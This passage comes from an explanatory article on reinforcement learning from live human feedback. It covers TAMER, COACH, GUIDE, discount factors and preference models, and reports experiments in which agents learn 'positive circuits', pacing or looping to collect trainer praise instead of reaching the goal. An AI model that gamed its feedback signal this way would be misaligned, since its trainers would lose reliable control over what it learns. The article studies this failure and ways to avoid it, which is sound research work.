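When c is positive, this grows with N, so generous feedback favours policies that take longer to finish, while a negative c favours policies that finish sooner, at whichever ending is nearest.

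Suppose a strict trainer gives the dog on its two tiles +0.5 for a step forward and −1 for a step back, with γ = 0.9. In the episodic version, going through the door from the near tile is worth 0.5 and pacing forever is worth about −2.9, so the dog goes in. Adding 0.5 to every reward gives the +1 and −0.5 of the earlier, more generous trainer, and the dog paces. In the continuing version, always stepping forward is worth 5 with the strict trainer and 10 with the generous one. Turning back once first is worth 3.5 and 8.5, which is 1.5 less in each case, so the dog goes in with either trainer.

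A continuing task protects only against trainers who are equally generous everywhere. The route through the goal is one loop among many, and when γ is close to 1, the agent prefers the loop with the highest average reward per step. If a trainer gives +1 for any step on the path, in either direction, pacing back and forth is worth exactly as much as entering the goal. Many trainers in the garden-path experiment gave feedback this way.

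### The maze without an ending

Knox and Stone repeated their maze experiment with 107 trainers, and the robot again ran VI-TAMER with the same five discount factors. Trainers saw the same task, since the robot had always gone back to the start after finding the water. The only difference was in the program's calculation, which now included the value of the start tile in the value of reaching the water.

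Of the 23 robots at γ = 0.99, 19 reached the water five times within 300 steps, the highest share in any group. The counts were 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. Only the difference between 0.99 and 1 came close to significance (p = 0.0574). Groups of about 20 are too small to rule out a modest effect of γ, but the drop in the episodic version was large enough to show up with groups of ten or fewer. Knox and Stone describe this as the first known case of people consistently training a non-myopic agent with live rewards.

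The weaker result at γ = 1 is expected because, without discounting, a robot that repeats any loop with net praise forever gets an unlimited return. The planner therefore has no sound basis for preferring the loop that goes through the water.

Trainers of far-sighted robots also no longer had to be harsh to succeed, as they did in the episodic version. At γ of 0, 0.7 and 0.9, trainers who gave more reward relative to punishment had more successful robots, as one would expect if people praise good performance. Excluding γ = 1, the balance of reward and punishment among successful trainers no longer changed with γ.

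### What the far-sighted robots had learned

So far, planning has only performed as well as myopic learning, which needs neither a map nor value iteration. Planning may have an advantage because a planner can learn the goal if the trainer's feedback contains it. Participants' accounts of their own training suggest that they often rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Such feedback may convey only a policy, not the goal.

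Knox and Stone ran two tests on the robots that had reached the water five times. In the first, they started each robot from ten tiles off the shortest route, some of which it might never have visited, and gave it 100 steps to reach the water. Robots with higher discount factors succeeded more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the water from all ten tiles. Some of this advantage could come from differences in how much the robots had wandered over these tiles during training.

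In the second test, the researchers blocked a tile on the shortest route, two tiles before the water. They set the predicted reward to zero for the two moves that used to lead into that tile, since no trainer had given feedback on bumping into the obstacle. The robots again had 100 steps.

| γ | Successfully trained robots | Robots that got round the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.7 | Not stated | 0 |
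| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

Knox and Stone take this as evidence that far-sighted agents learn the goal itself. The first test has a more modest explanation. A planner that has learned only that one route earns a lot of praise will head for that route from anywhere on its map, and the route happens to lead to the water. The obstacle test is harder to explain this way, because the obstacle blocks the praised route just before the end. But a robot might still go round it just to get back to the start and collect praise for the early steps again. Whether the robot has learned the goal or the route makes no practical difference to a trainer who wants it to reach the water, but it might if someone moved the water.

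Ten of the 19 robots at γ = 0.99 failed the obstacle test, although they had a map and a nearly perfect planner and so could have worked out a detour. In a continuing task, positive circuits do no harm as long as a better loop runs through the goal. The obstacle made the loop through the goal longer, so perhaps a loop on the familiar side of the obstacle was now worth more.

### Planners that can't cover the whole task

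No program can keep recalculating the value of every state in a task with billions of them, so most planners concentrate on states the agent could soon reach. To test the effect of this focus, Knox and Stone built a second version, aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulated 40-step paths from the robot's current tile. It chose the paths with Upper Confidence Trees, a search method first used in games such as Go. As a result, it updated the values of nearby tiles many times but rarely or never updated those of distant tiles.

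At γ = 0.99 in the continuing maze, 22 people trained the full planner and 19 trained the local one. The full planner first reached the water after a mean of 93 steps, and the local planner after 272. The full planner was also far more likely to reach the water ten times (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone suspect that generous feedback caused the problem again. All values started at zero. Since most feedback was positive, the values of frequently updated tiles rose above zero, while those of distant tiles stayed at zero. The robot therefore kept returning to familiar places, and their tiles were updated even more. It also never reached the tiles near the water, so its trainer could not praise it there.

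The calculation with the constant c doesn't help here, because it concerns the best policy, which this robot hadn't found. Adding a constant to the value of every tile is harmless, but adding it only to the tiles the program has considered makes the others look worse by comparison.

The local planner also made fewer updates per step, a median of 589 against 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much, since four times as many updates would have extended its exhaustive search by less than one step. They did not test this by giving both planners the same number of updates.

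One remedy is to start with high values, so that unvisited tiles look attractive. Knox and Stone ruled this out for complex tasks in their 2013 paper, *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*. The robot would have to try nearly everything, including much that its trainer had just punished, and would seem unable to learn. The reward model also changes with every key press, so the program would have to either reset the high values repeatedly, losing what it had worked out, or set them only once, in which case they would soon have no effect. A year later, Knox and Stone thought that mildly optimistic values, or starting from an estimate of the average reward, might work.

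Making the task continuing had no clear overall benefit with the local planner. However, robots seemed less likely to relapse after a perfect run: about 4 of 11 relapsed in the continuing task, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic one (p = 0.09).

The results for the mountain car were more encouraging. Knox and Stone took the 19 reward models from their earlier experiment and sent the car back to the start whenever it reached the top. The learning program again updated mainly the states it visited. At every γ they tried from 0.3 upwards, the car took fewer steps per attempt than in the episodic version, with 4.7 fewer at 0.3 and 153.3 fewer at 0.99. It did best at 0.7, where it took 8.4 fewer steps than the myopic car, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.246). Its performance got steadily worse above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

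In the last experiment, 59 people trained robots at γ = 0.99 in the maze with the pit. The full planner again did best in the continuing version, where it was far more likely to reach the water ten times than in the episodic version (p < 0.0001). But in the episodic version, the local planner beat the full planner on this measure (p = 0.0365).

Knox and Stone's explanation is that the worse planner was less likely to find the positive circuits in its trainer's feedback. Ho and colleagues gave a similar reason for why their planning dogs were the hardest to teach. In both cases, a fault in the planner partly offset a fault in its objective. Designers should not rely on this, because a faster computer could improve such an agent's planning and so make its behavior worse.

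Knox and Stone concluded that people building practical systems should use myopic learning for now, and that researchers should study far-sighted learning in continuing tasks.

### Shorter plans for inaccurate models

Looking less far ahead can also help for a reason unrelated to human trainers. An agent usually has to estimate from experience where its actions lead, and a long plan can look good only because of errors in those estimates. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that an agent may therefore earn more reward over the long run by planning with a lower γ than the one used to evaluate it.

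They compare this to overfitting, in which a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data. With known rewards and no ties, only one policy can be best at γ = 0, regardless of where the actions lead. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on where the actions lead. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies. Unless every state offers the same top reward, at least 256 of them could be best when γ is close enough to 1. A planner with little data then has many wrong policies it could choose.

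Jiang and colleagues put a limit on the loss from planning with γ when the agent's performance counts at a higher discount factor, γₑ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than:

(γₑ − γ)R / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2SAP / δ) / 2n]

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be best at γ, and n is how often the agent has tried each action in each state. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it disappears when γ reaches γₑ. The second is the loss from the inaccurate model. It rises with γ and shrinks as n grows, so the best γ is usually an intermediate value that increases with more data.

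Experiments on 1,000 random problems of this size followed the same pattern. The agents learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded ten-step journeys, and their performance was evaluated at γₑ = 0.99. The best γ for planning rose with the number of journeys, but on average it was well below 0.99 even with 50.

Upper Confidence Trees behaved similarly in a game about collecting rocks. The deepest search tried was never the best, and the best depth increased when the program could simulate more trajectories. The 40-step trajectories in aVI-TAMER may therefore have been too long for the number it could simulate, though nobody seems to have tried shorter ones.

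Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derived a limit that also depends on the task's structure. A myopic agent loses nothing if its actions don't affect which state comes next. The results suggest that short horizons may be especially useful when the agent sees only part of its situation, as most robots do.

A lower γ is attractive both when an agent's model is inaccurate and when the agent misreads the feedback, but more data helps only with the first problem. With more experience, the agent can better estimate where its actions lead and so safely plan further ahead. If it treats comments on its behaviour as a quantity to collect, more experience only helps it collect more. The episodic mountain car agents at γ = 1 got worse with practice, whereas more data should have helped if the problem were an inaccurate model.

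A reward model learned from a few minutes of key presses can have both faults. More presses will correct its random errors, but they will also make it represent more accurately any positive circuit that the trainer has created.

### Live scores as reward in larger games

Ten years after Knox and Stone's article, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used live human scores as ordinary reward at γ = 0.99 in episodic tasks. This combination had failed in the maze, but it worked well in *GUIDE*.

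Their 50 trainers had no previous experience of the tasks or the algorithms. They gave a continuous score between −1 and +1 by moving a mouse pointer up and down a window, instead of pressing keys. The program assumed a fixed delay of one or two seconds, depending on the game, and added each score to the game's own reward. The three games were a version of *Bowling*, a maze where the agent searched for treasure while seeing only the parts it had explored, and a maze where it chased another player.

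People guided each agent for ten minutes, then a network trained to imitate their scores replaced them for another ten. In *Bowling* all the methods did about equally well. In the two maze games, agents guided by the 15 trainers who did best on cognitive tests had success rates up to 30 per cent higher than the same learning program without a trainer. GUIDE beat a modernised, myopic Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points, averaged over all 50 trainers.

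This is good evidence that live scores can speed up learning, but not that planning over them is better than using them myopically. Deep TAMER learned only from human feedback, while GUIDE also received the game's reward. The two methods also collected feedback differently, since trainers gave Deep TAMER separate positive and negative signals. Zhang and colleagues used a single discount factor for GUIDE, so their results can't show how much of its success came from looking ahead.

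The conditions also differed from Knox and Stone's in ways that make positive circuits much less likely.

| | Knox and Stone's maze | Maze games in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the trainer | ±1 per press, stronger with repeated presses | A score from −1 to +1 |
| Reward for each step from the game | None | −1 |
| Reward at the goal from the game | None | +10 |
| Time available | 300 or 450 steps per session | 15 seconds per attempt |

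The penalty of −1 per step matters most. The trainer's feedback can add at most 1 to it, so a step that doesn't reach the goal never earns more than zero. The agent therefore can't accumulate reward by going around a loop (a positive circuit), and the +10 for reaching the goal gives it a reason to finish early. Knox and Stone had rejected all-negative feedback because the designer would need to know that every ending was good, but Zhang and colleagues knew the goal and programmed a reward for it.

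The short time limit alone would not have been enough. The agents seem to have made about two decisions a second, or 30 per attempt. Without the penalty, constant full approval for 30 steps at γ = 0.99 would be worth about 26, well above the 10 for the treasure. *Bowling* is safe because every game has ten rolls, so N is the same for every policy and a generous trainer adds the same amount to all of them.

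### When the scores drift

A planner that keeps training on a copy of its trainer's scores needs those scores to mean the same thing throughout. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the recordings of the same 50 trainers and found that similar behaviour often got very different scores at different times. They suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for the target. Their evidence is mainly visual, from plots and pairs of similar-looking clips, so inattention could explain some of the variation.

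To address this, they compared scores only with others given at nearly the same time. They divided the recordings into overlapping five-second windows of ten scores each and compared every pair within a window, which gives 45 comparisons per window. Two scores counted as a tie if they differed by less than 5 per cent of the full range. They used these comparisons to fit a separate reward model for each trainer. In a second version, all 50 models voted on every pair, and a final model was fitted to the share of votes.

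After the human phase, the agents trained for another 15 minutes in *Bowling* and 50 minutes in the maze games. The individual models beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, but scored slightly below it in the treasure game with all 50 trainers. The voting version did best throughout, and in both maze games it also beat a detailed reward that experts had designed.

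Pooling everyone's comparisons to train one model worked better in *Bowling* but not in the maze games, where trainers' standards may have conflicted more. Voting is often impractical because few people who want to train a robot have 49 others to help them.

Comparisons remove a trainer's general level of generosity from the data, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change which is higher. But the program can't learn from comparisons what that level should be, and the level still matters in tasks that can end early.

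### Robots that get their goal from elsewhere

Most recent work on training real robots also doesn't use human feedback as the only reward. Bahrpeyma distinguishes methods that replace the task's reward with human feedback, such as TAMER, from methods that use feedback to guide learning. The robot systems mostly take their goal from a simple success signal. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the robot gets 10 for completing its task and −0.05 for every other step, so it loses reward if it loops without reaching the goal. A person helps by taking over the controls when the robot goes wrong.

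People's interventions can be as inconsistent as their scores. *GAINS* (2026) deals with people who step in at different moments in similar situations because they react slowly or their judgement changes. Its program estimates the whole range of returns that could follow an action, while most programs estimate only the average.

Other researchers still turn human input into a detailed reward. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that uses occasional human interventions to adjust a robot's reward as it learns. Across six tasks, the system needed 28 per cent less human effort than competing methods. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded stretches of behaviour, and a standard reinforcement-learning program then trained on reward models learned from their ratings. The participants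 often gave different ratings to stretches that had earned similar rewards in the original task, so simulated raters that only follow the task's reward are a poor substitute for people.

Simple good-or-bad ratings are also still used. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes them as quick and easy to give, but notes that a robot needs more of them because each carries little information. The study compares robots that ask for ratings at regular intervals with robots that wait for people to offer them.

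*OHP-RL* (2026) goes furthest in separating human feedback from reward. When a person takes over from the robot, the program records the person's action as better than the robot's. It then adjusts the policy towards the person's action and away from the robot's, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues. A learned weight determines how strongly the person's choice counts in each situation. Interventions never enter the robot's return, so it can plan for the success reward without any incentive to provoke more of them.

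## What if feedback judges the agent's current behaviour?

A trainer's scores for the same action may change over time because the trainer compares each action with what the agent usually does. Animal trainers do this on purpose when they reward a sniff with a click early in a session and ignore it later. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, calls feedback *policy-independent* if it depends only on the quality of the action, and *policy-dependent* if it also depends on the agent's current policy. TAMER, Policy Shaping and SABL all assume policy-independent feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption before building COACH.

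### One step, three histories

The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest permitted route.

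Each worker watched the dog make three trips and judged every step on a slider from −50 to +50. The dog followed a script. Its first two trips were both bad, both alright or both good, depending on the worker's group, but its third trip was always alright. The first step of that trip was therefore the same in every group.

| First two trips | Mean feedback on the step | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
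|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | p < 0.05, one-sided |

Workers tended to praise the detour if the dog had behaved worse before, and to punish it otherwise. Feedback after worse behaviour differed from feedback in each of the other groups (p < 0.01 for both comparisons). The evidence that this feedback was positive on average is weaker, since the result would miss the usual significance threshold on a two-sided test. Feedback also varied widely, and some workers punished the detour even though it was an improvement.

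Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, as Cobot's users did. This decline could be a sign of policy-dependent feedback, but the trainers may also have been tired or bored. Boredom wouldn't explain a switch from punishing a step to praising it.

### Why praise fades

MacGlashan and colleagues propose modelling this feedback as the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a learner can choose between three actions with values of 1, 2 and 3. If it nearly always takes the same one, V(s) is roughly the value of that action.

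| The learner's usual action | Feedback on the worst action | Feedback on the middle action | Feedback on the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Middle | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Best | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action earns +1 when the learner usually does worse and −1 when it usually does better, which matches the feedback people gave the bad and good dogs. But the model predicts zero for the alright dog, which was doing what it always did, and that dog got the harshest feedback. Its trainers may have lost patience on seeing the same detour for the third time. They may also have treated the step as wrong in itself, which would explain the good dog's feedback too. The experiment shows that people take past behaviour into account, but their feedback seems to reflect both whether an action is right and whether it is better than before, rather than advantage alone.

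As with the dog on the two tiles, praise of this kind fades as the learner improves. Say the learner takes the best action with probability p and one other action the rest of the time. Then V = pQ(best) + (1 − p)Q(other), and the advantage of the best action is:

A(best) = (1 − p) × [Q(best) − Q(other)]

If the two actions' values differ by 2, the feedback for the better action is 1.8 when the learner takes it 10% of the time, 1 at 50%, and 0.2 at 90%. Meanwhile the penalty for the other action grows, because its advantage is −p × 2, where p is the probability of taking the better action. The average feedback is p(1 − p) × 2 − (1 − p)p × 2 = 0 however good or bad the learner is, so a plot of total feedback would show no progress.

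Gradually reducing praise saves the trainer work, and nobody has to decide when training ends and normal use begins. But this is useful only if the agent keeps behaving well after the praise stops.

### COACH: a trainer in place of the critic

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An ordinary actor-critic program has two parts. The actor is a policy that gives each action a probability, π(s, a), which depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. The critic estimates how good each state is and checks whether things went better or worse than expected:

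δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. With accurate state values, δ equals the action's advantage on average. If a trainer's feedback is already an advantage, the program doesn't need a critic. COACH therefore uses the feedback, f, in its place:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The step size α sets how much each signal changes the policy, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) stops the agent from reinforcing some actions more just because it takes them more often.

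Suppose an agent has three equally likely actions, each with a preference of 0, and its probabilities are proportional to e raised to the preference. It takes one action and the trainer gives +1. With α = 0.3, that action's preference rises to 0.2 and the others fall to −0.1, so the chosen action's probability rises from 33 to 40 per cent. Feedback of −1 would lower it to 27 per cent, and silence would leave it at 33.

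This update uses only the feedback on the action itself, without predicting later feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback f equals Q(s, a) on average, the update still moves the policy in the direction that increases its long-term discounted return. The trainer looks ahead by judging where an action will lead, given how the agent currently behaves. The method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

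The result also holds if the trainer adds or subtracts the same amount for every action in a state. The advantage, for example, subtracts V(s). A trainer might also be unusually generous in one corner of a maze. The extra praise for an action there makes it more likely and the others less likely, but these effects cancel on average because the probabilities must add up to 1. An agent planning to collect praise, however, would have a reason to stay in that corner.

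Real trainers react late and skip many actions. For use in real time, COACH looks back d steps to allow for the trainer's reaction time and keeps an *eligibility trace*, e, a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + αfe

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly older actions fade from the record. At λ = 0, only one action gets credit, while at higher values praise also strengthens the actions that led up to the praised one. This helps when feedback is rare, but it brings back some of the far-sightedness that the basic update avoids. When λ is high, the generous corner becomes attractive again, because praise given there also strengthens the steps that lead to it.

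### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, sending +1, −1 or +4. They allowed about 0.2 seconds for the trainer's reaction time. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the credit halved roughly every 0.45 seconds. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so the credit would take nearly four minutes to halve.

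The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including the time the trainer spent checking them. It learned to follow a pink ball, to approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near, and to hide by backing away from a near ball and turning away from a far one. It also learned to go to a cylinder with an orange top, and to travel back and forth between the cylinder and the ball.

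The trainer used luring to teach the robot to approach the cylinder. Once the robot followed the ball reliably, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then gave +4. Because the trace was long, this one signal strengthened the whole sequence of turning towards the cylinder, driving up to it and stopping. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball, much as a dog learns to sit without a treat in front of its nose.

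TAMER learned the three behaviours that involved only the ball, but failed at the other two. It couldn't learn from the lure because it divided each signal among actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. For the trips back and forth, the trainer taught the ball and cylinder parts separately, and TAMER forgot some of the first while learning the second.

The researchers then set up a case in which praising an action made TAMER unlearn it. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used a burst of rapid presses, which the program added into one large reward, to teach it to stay still, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When the trainer showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

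TAMER treats each signal as an example of the reward it should predict. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A single +1 for staying pulls that prediction down towards 1, and once it drops below 3, the robot drives off. TAMER is therefore a poor match for trainers whose praise fades as the learner improves. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

The robot study is a demonstration and gives little evidence of how well ordinary people would train the robot. Its only trainer knew how COACH worked and chose methods that suited it. Someone equally familiar with TAMER would probably not have followed a burst of presses with a single press.

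### Simulated trainers with different habits

For a more controlled comparison, MacGlashan and colleagues simulated trainers on an 8 × 5 grid. The goal was worth +5 and lay at the end of a row of squares worth −1 each, so the agent had to go round them. Each of three programs learned from each of three kinds of feedback, with 99 runs per combination. The third program was Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values and, at γ = 0.99, plans far ahead.

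| Feedback | COACH | TAMER | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | Poor at λ = 0, reasonable at λ = 0.9 | Could fail to learn | Learned well |
| +1 for each correct action, +5 at the goal, −1 for a bad square | Learned well | Learned slightly better than COACH | Failed because of positive circuits |
| Advantage of each action | Learned best | Very poor at first; 29 per cent of runs never improved | Mostly poor; 14 per cent of runs still failed after 100 attempts |

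Each program did best with the feedback it was designed for, but only COACH worked with all three kinds, provided it had a trace for the task rewards. The figure for TAMER may not reflect the real program, because the researchers used a simplified version that added up the feedback for each action, so early praise for a mediocre action stayed in the total. The real program corrects its predictions towards the latest feedback, which lets new feedback replace old but can also cause unlearning, as it did on the robot.

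In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed the same three kinds of feedback mathematically and found that the original COACH can settle on the wrong policy because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, one choice gives a reward of 10 immediately, while the other gives 4 immediately and 10 a step later. At γ = 0.5, the second choice is worth 9, so the first is better. But COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and picks the second, because its undiscounted total is 14.

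Their version, E-COACH, keeps a full trace (λ = 1) and multiplies each update by γ raised to the number of steps since the start. They proved it converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum or a saddle point. With a full trace, an action gets credit for all the feedback that follows it, so E-COACH in effect trains the agent to plan for future feedback. This suits task rewards, which are meant to be added up. It also does no harm with advantages, because later advantages average zero as long as the agent follows its current policy.

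For the remaining kind of feedback, in which the trainer gives 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, the proof assumes that the feedback never stops. Under that assumption, an agent that always acts correctly earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and no other policy can earn more. If the session instead ends at the door, then at γ = 0.99 the dog on the far tile earns 1 + γ = 1.99 by going in, but about 50 by pacing forever, because every second step is correct.

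In Shah and colleagues' own simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH and Q-learning both did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with task rewards and struggled with advantages, even though this version corrected its predictions. Q-learning had gone in circles in the earlier comparison. Judging by the proof, the difference may be due to what happens after the agent reaches the goal.

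### Deep COACH and its memory

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues extended COACH to learn from images in the game Minecraft. The agent had to find a gold block in a room or walk clockwise around the room's edge. Like Deep TAMER, the extended version started with a network already trained to compress the images.

Two of the researchers acted as trainers. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals, while the original COACH failed to learn reliably from the same images. Most of the early signals were negative, and the trainers gave less and less feedback as the agent improved. By the end of the patrol task, they had almost stopped giving feedback, and the agent mostly kept patrolling.

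To learn this much from so few signals, Deep COACH uses each one many times. It stores every signal with up to ten of the steps that came before it, and repeatedly samples these records at random. Because the policy changes in the meantime, it multiplies the weight of each old action by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when it was taken. An action whose probability has risen from 20 to 80 per cent counts four times as much.

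This ratio accounts for changes in how often the agent takes the action, but it doesn't update the trainer's feedback. If the trainer gave +1 because the action was an improvement at the time, the record still holds +1 after the agent has learned a better one. Late in the patrol task, Deep COACH sometimes cut across the middle of the room, which Arumugam and colleagues attribute to updates from its stored experience. It usually recovered after a few more updates. Deep TAMER had similar lapses, and some were permanent. Outdated feedback could have contributed to the lapses, but neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

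### When a verdict goes out of date

Outdated praise can mislead even a myopic agent. In the earlier example with three actions worth 1, 2 and 3, the trainer gives the middle action +1 while the agent is still choosing the worst one. The agent then discovers the best action, and the trainer's praise for it fades. If a reward model lowers its prediction for the best action to 0.2 but still predicts +1 for the middle action, the agent goes back to the middle action. The trainer can correct this with negative feedback, but only while watching the agent.

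A planner has a further problem, because it adds up verdicts from different times. In a task without chance events, the advantage is:

A(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The advantage is the task's own reward plus a change in potential, with V as the potential. Rewards of this form can't make a loop rewarding unless it already was in the original task. A planner could therefore safely treat advantages as reward, as long as they were all measured against the same policy. Once the learner improves, V changes, and the old and new potentials no longer cancel around a loop.

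Suppose the trainer wants the dog on the two tiles to get indoors quickly, so each step earns a reward of −1, with no discounting. At first the dog dawdles on the far tile, taking five steps on average to leave it, then goes straight through the door. The far tile has a value of −6 and the near tile −1. Later the dog stops dawdling, and the far tile's value rises to −2.

| Step | Feedback for the early dog | Feedback for the improved dog | Early praise combined with later scolding |
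|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from the far tile | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Back from the near tile | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| Round trip | −2 | −2 | +2 |

Going through the door earns 0 in every column. If all the feedback comes from one period, pacing loses 2 per round, and the dog goes in. But the dog may not have tried stepping back until after it had improved. Its record then holds +4 for the step forward and −2 for the step back, so pacing gains 2 per round and a planner will pace forever, even though the trainer judged both steps correctly at the time. A myopic agent with the same record would still step forward and then go through the door, because 0 is better than −2.

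Some evidence suggests that combining old and new feedback can hurt training. When Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit on which scores their program could compare, the resulting agents did worse. This would be expected if trainers' standards changed with the agent's ability, but standards that changed for any other reason would have the same effect. Bahrpeyma says it is an open question whether treating such signals as reward makes other adaptive methods unstable.

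The obvious remedy is to collect new feedback as the agent changes. *CueLearner* (2025) learns a model of a trainer's relative feedback and uses it to refine the agent's actions repeatedly. Each refinement takes the agent further from the behaviour the trainer saw, which makes the model less reliable, so one version of the method collects new feedback after every round. *CAFE* (2026) does something similar for search agents built on language models, using a critic that changes along with the agent. The critic's comments were mostly about misread results and mixed-up entities early in training, but were more often about repeated queries and unnecessary tool calls by the end.

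Feedback that measures only improvement also has drawbacks. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) considers scoring a language model's revised answer by how much it improves on the first attempt. If both answers are correct, the score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the revision, even when it is a clean solution worth imitating. The score is also noisy because it depends on a single first attempt. The paper's preferred method compares the revision with the average of several first attempts.

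### Can trainers judge this way?

To give an advantage as feedback, a trainer has to know what the agent usually does. People judged this well in Ho and colleagues' garden experiment. They rated the dog's ability accurately, and their ratings of its day-to-day improvement had an average correlation of 0.85 with the real change. But that dog had nine tiles to walk on, and a single error rate controlled all its mistakes. MacGlashan and colleagues made this easier still by telling trainers how good the dog was. A robot might be competent in one room and incompetent in the next, and no one has shown that people can keep track of such differences.

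The agent's visible behaviour can also be misleading. Deep COACH always took its most probable action, so that trainers could see what it had learned. It also kept the probabilities of all the actions close together, so that a few feedback signals would be enough to change which action it took. Trainers therefore saw the agent consistently choose actions that its policy only slightly favoured. Even if they had judged that behaviour perfectly, their feedback would not have equalled the advantage for the policy.

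The other doubt is that trainers' praise fades more slowly than the theory predicts, and perhaps never completely. In Ho and colleagues' longer experiment, people were still rewarding correct steps after a week without mistakes, when the advantage would be zero.

COACH can tolerate this better than its derivation suggests. With a short trace, steady praise for the right action and scolding for the wrong one still move the policy in the right direction in each state, and the simulated agents learned well from similar feedback. With a long trace, praise also strengthens earlier actions, including a step back that let the dog earn the praise again. A short trace is therefore safer if the trainer rewards every correct step, but a trainer who waits for the result needs a longer one.

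## Do comparisons between behaviours avoid the problem?

People often find it easier to pick the better of two attempts than to score either one. But many programs that learn from such choices convert them into a reward and plan to collect it, so comparisons don't rule out positive circuits. A positive circuit can appear even when every choice was correct, because the choices don't determine how high the rewards should be overall. Chat models mostly avoid this problem because their usual training gives each response a single score.

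### How choices become rewards

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour. They fitted a reward model to the choices, and the agent then tried to collect as much predicted reward as it could. Many later systems, including chat models, use the same formula to link choices to scores. If the two stretches score S₁ and S₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is:

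P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S₁ − S₂)))

If the first stretch scores 1 point more than the second, people should choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 4 points more, about 98 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

### Summed reward or regret

The formula leaves open what the scores measure. Most programs assume that people add up the rewards within each stretch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall *regret*:

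regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards + V\*(end)]

Here V\*(s) is the return from state s under the best possible policy.

Suppose a dog is five steps from the door and loses 1 point for every step it takes. In one stretch it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both stretches have a total reward of −2, so a person who adds up rewards would be indifferent. But the first leaves the dog three steps from the door, for an overall loss of 5 points, which is the smallest possible, so the regret is 0. The second leaves it seven steps away, for an overall loss of 9 points and a regret of 4. A person who judges by regret would pick the first stretch about 98 per cent of the time.

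Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while the other scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. Only the second has lost any reward so far, so adding up rewards favours the first. Someone who adds up rewards would also approve of buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, while someone who judges by regret would call it a bad decision.

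The regret of a stretch of behaviour is the negative of the sum of its steps' optimal advantages. The *optimal advantage* of an action, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), compares it with the best action available. Unlike the feedback that COACH assumes, regret doesn't change as the agent improves.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

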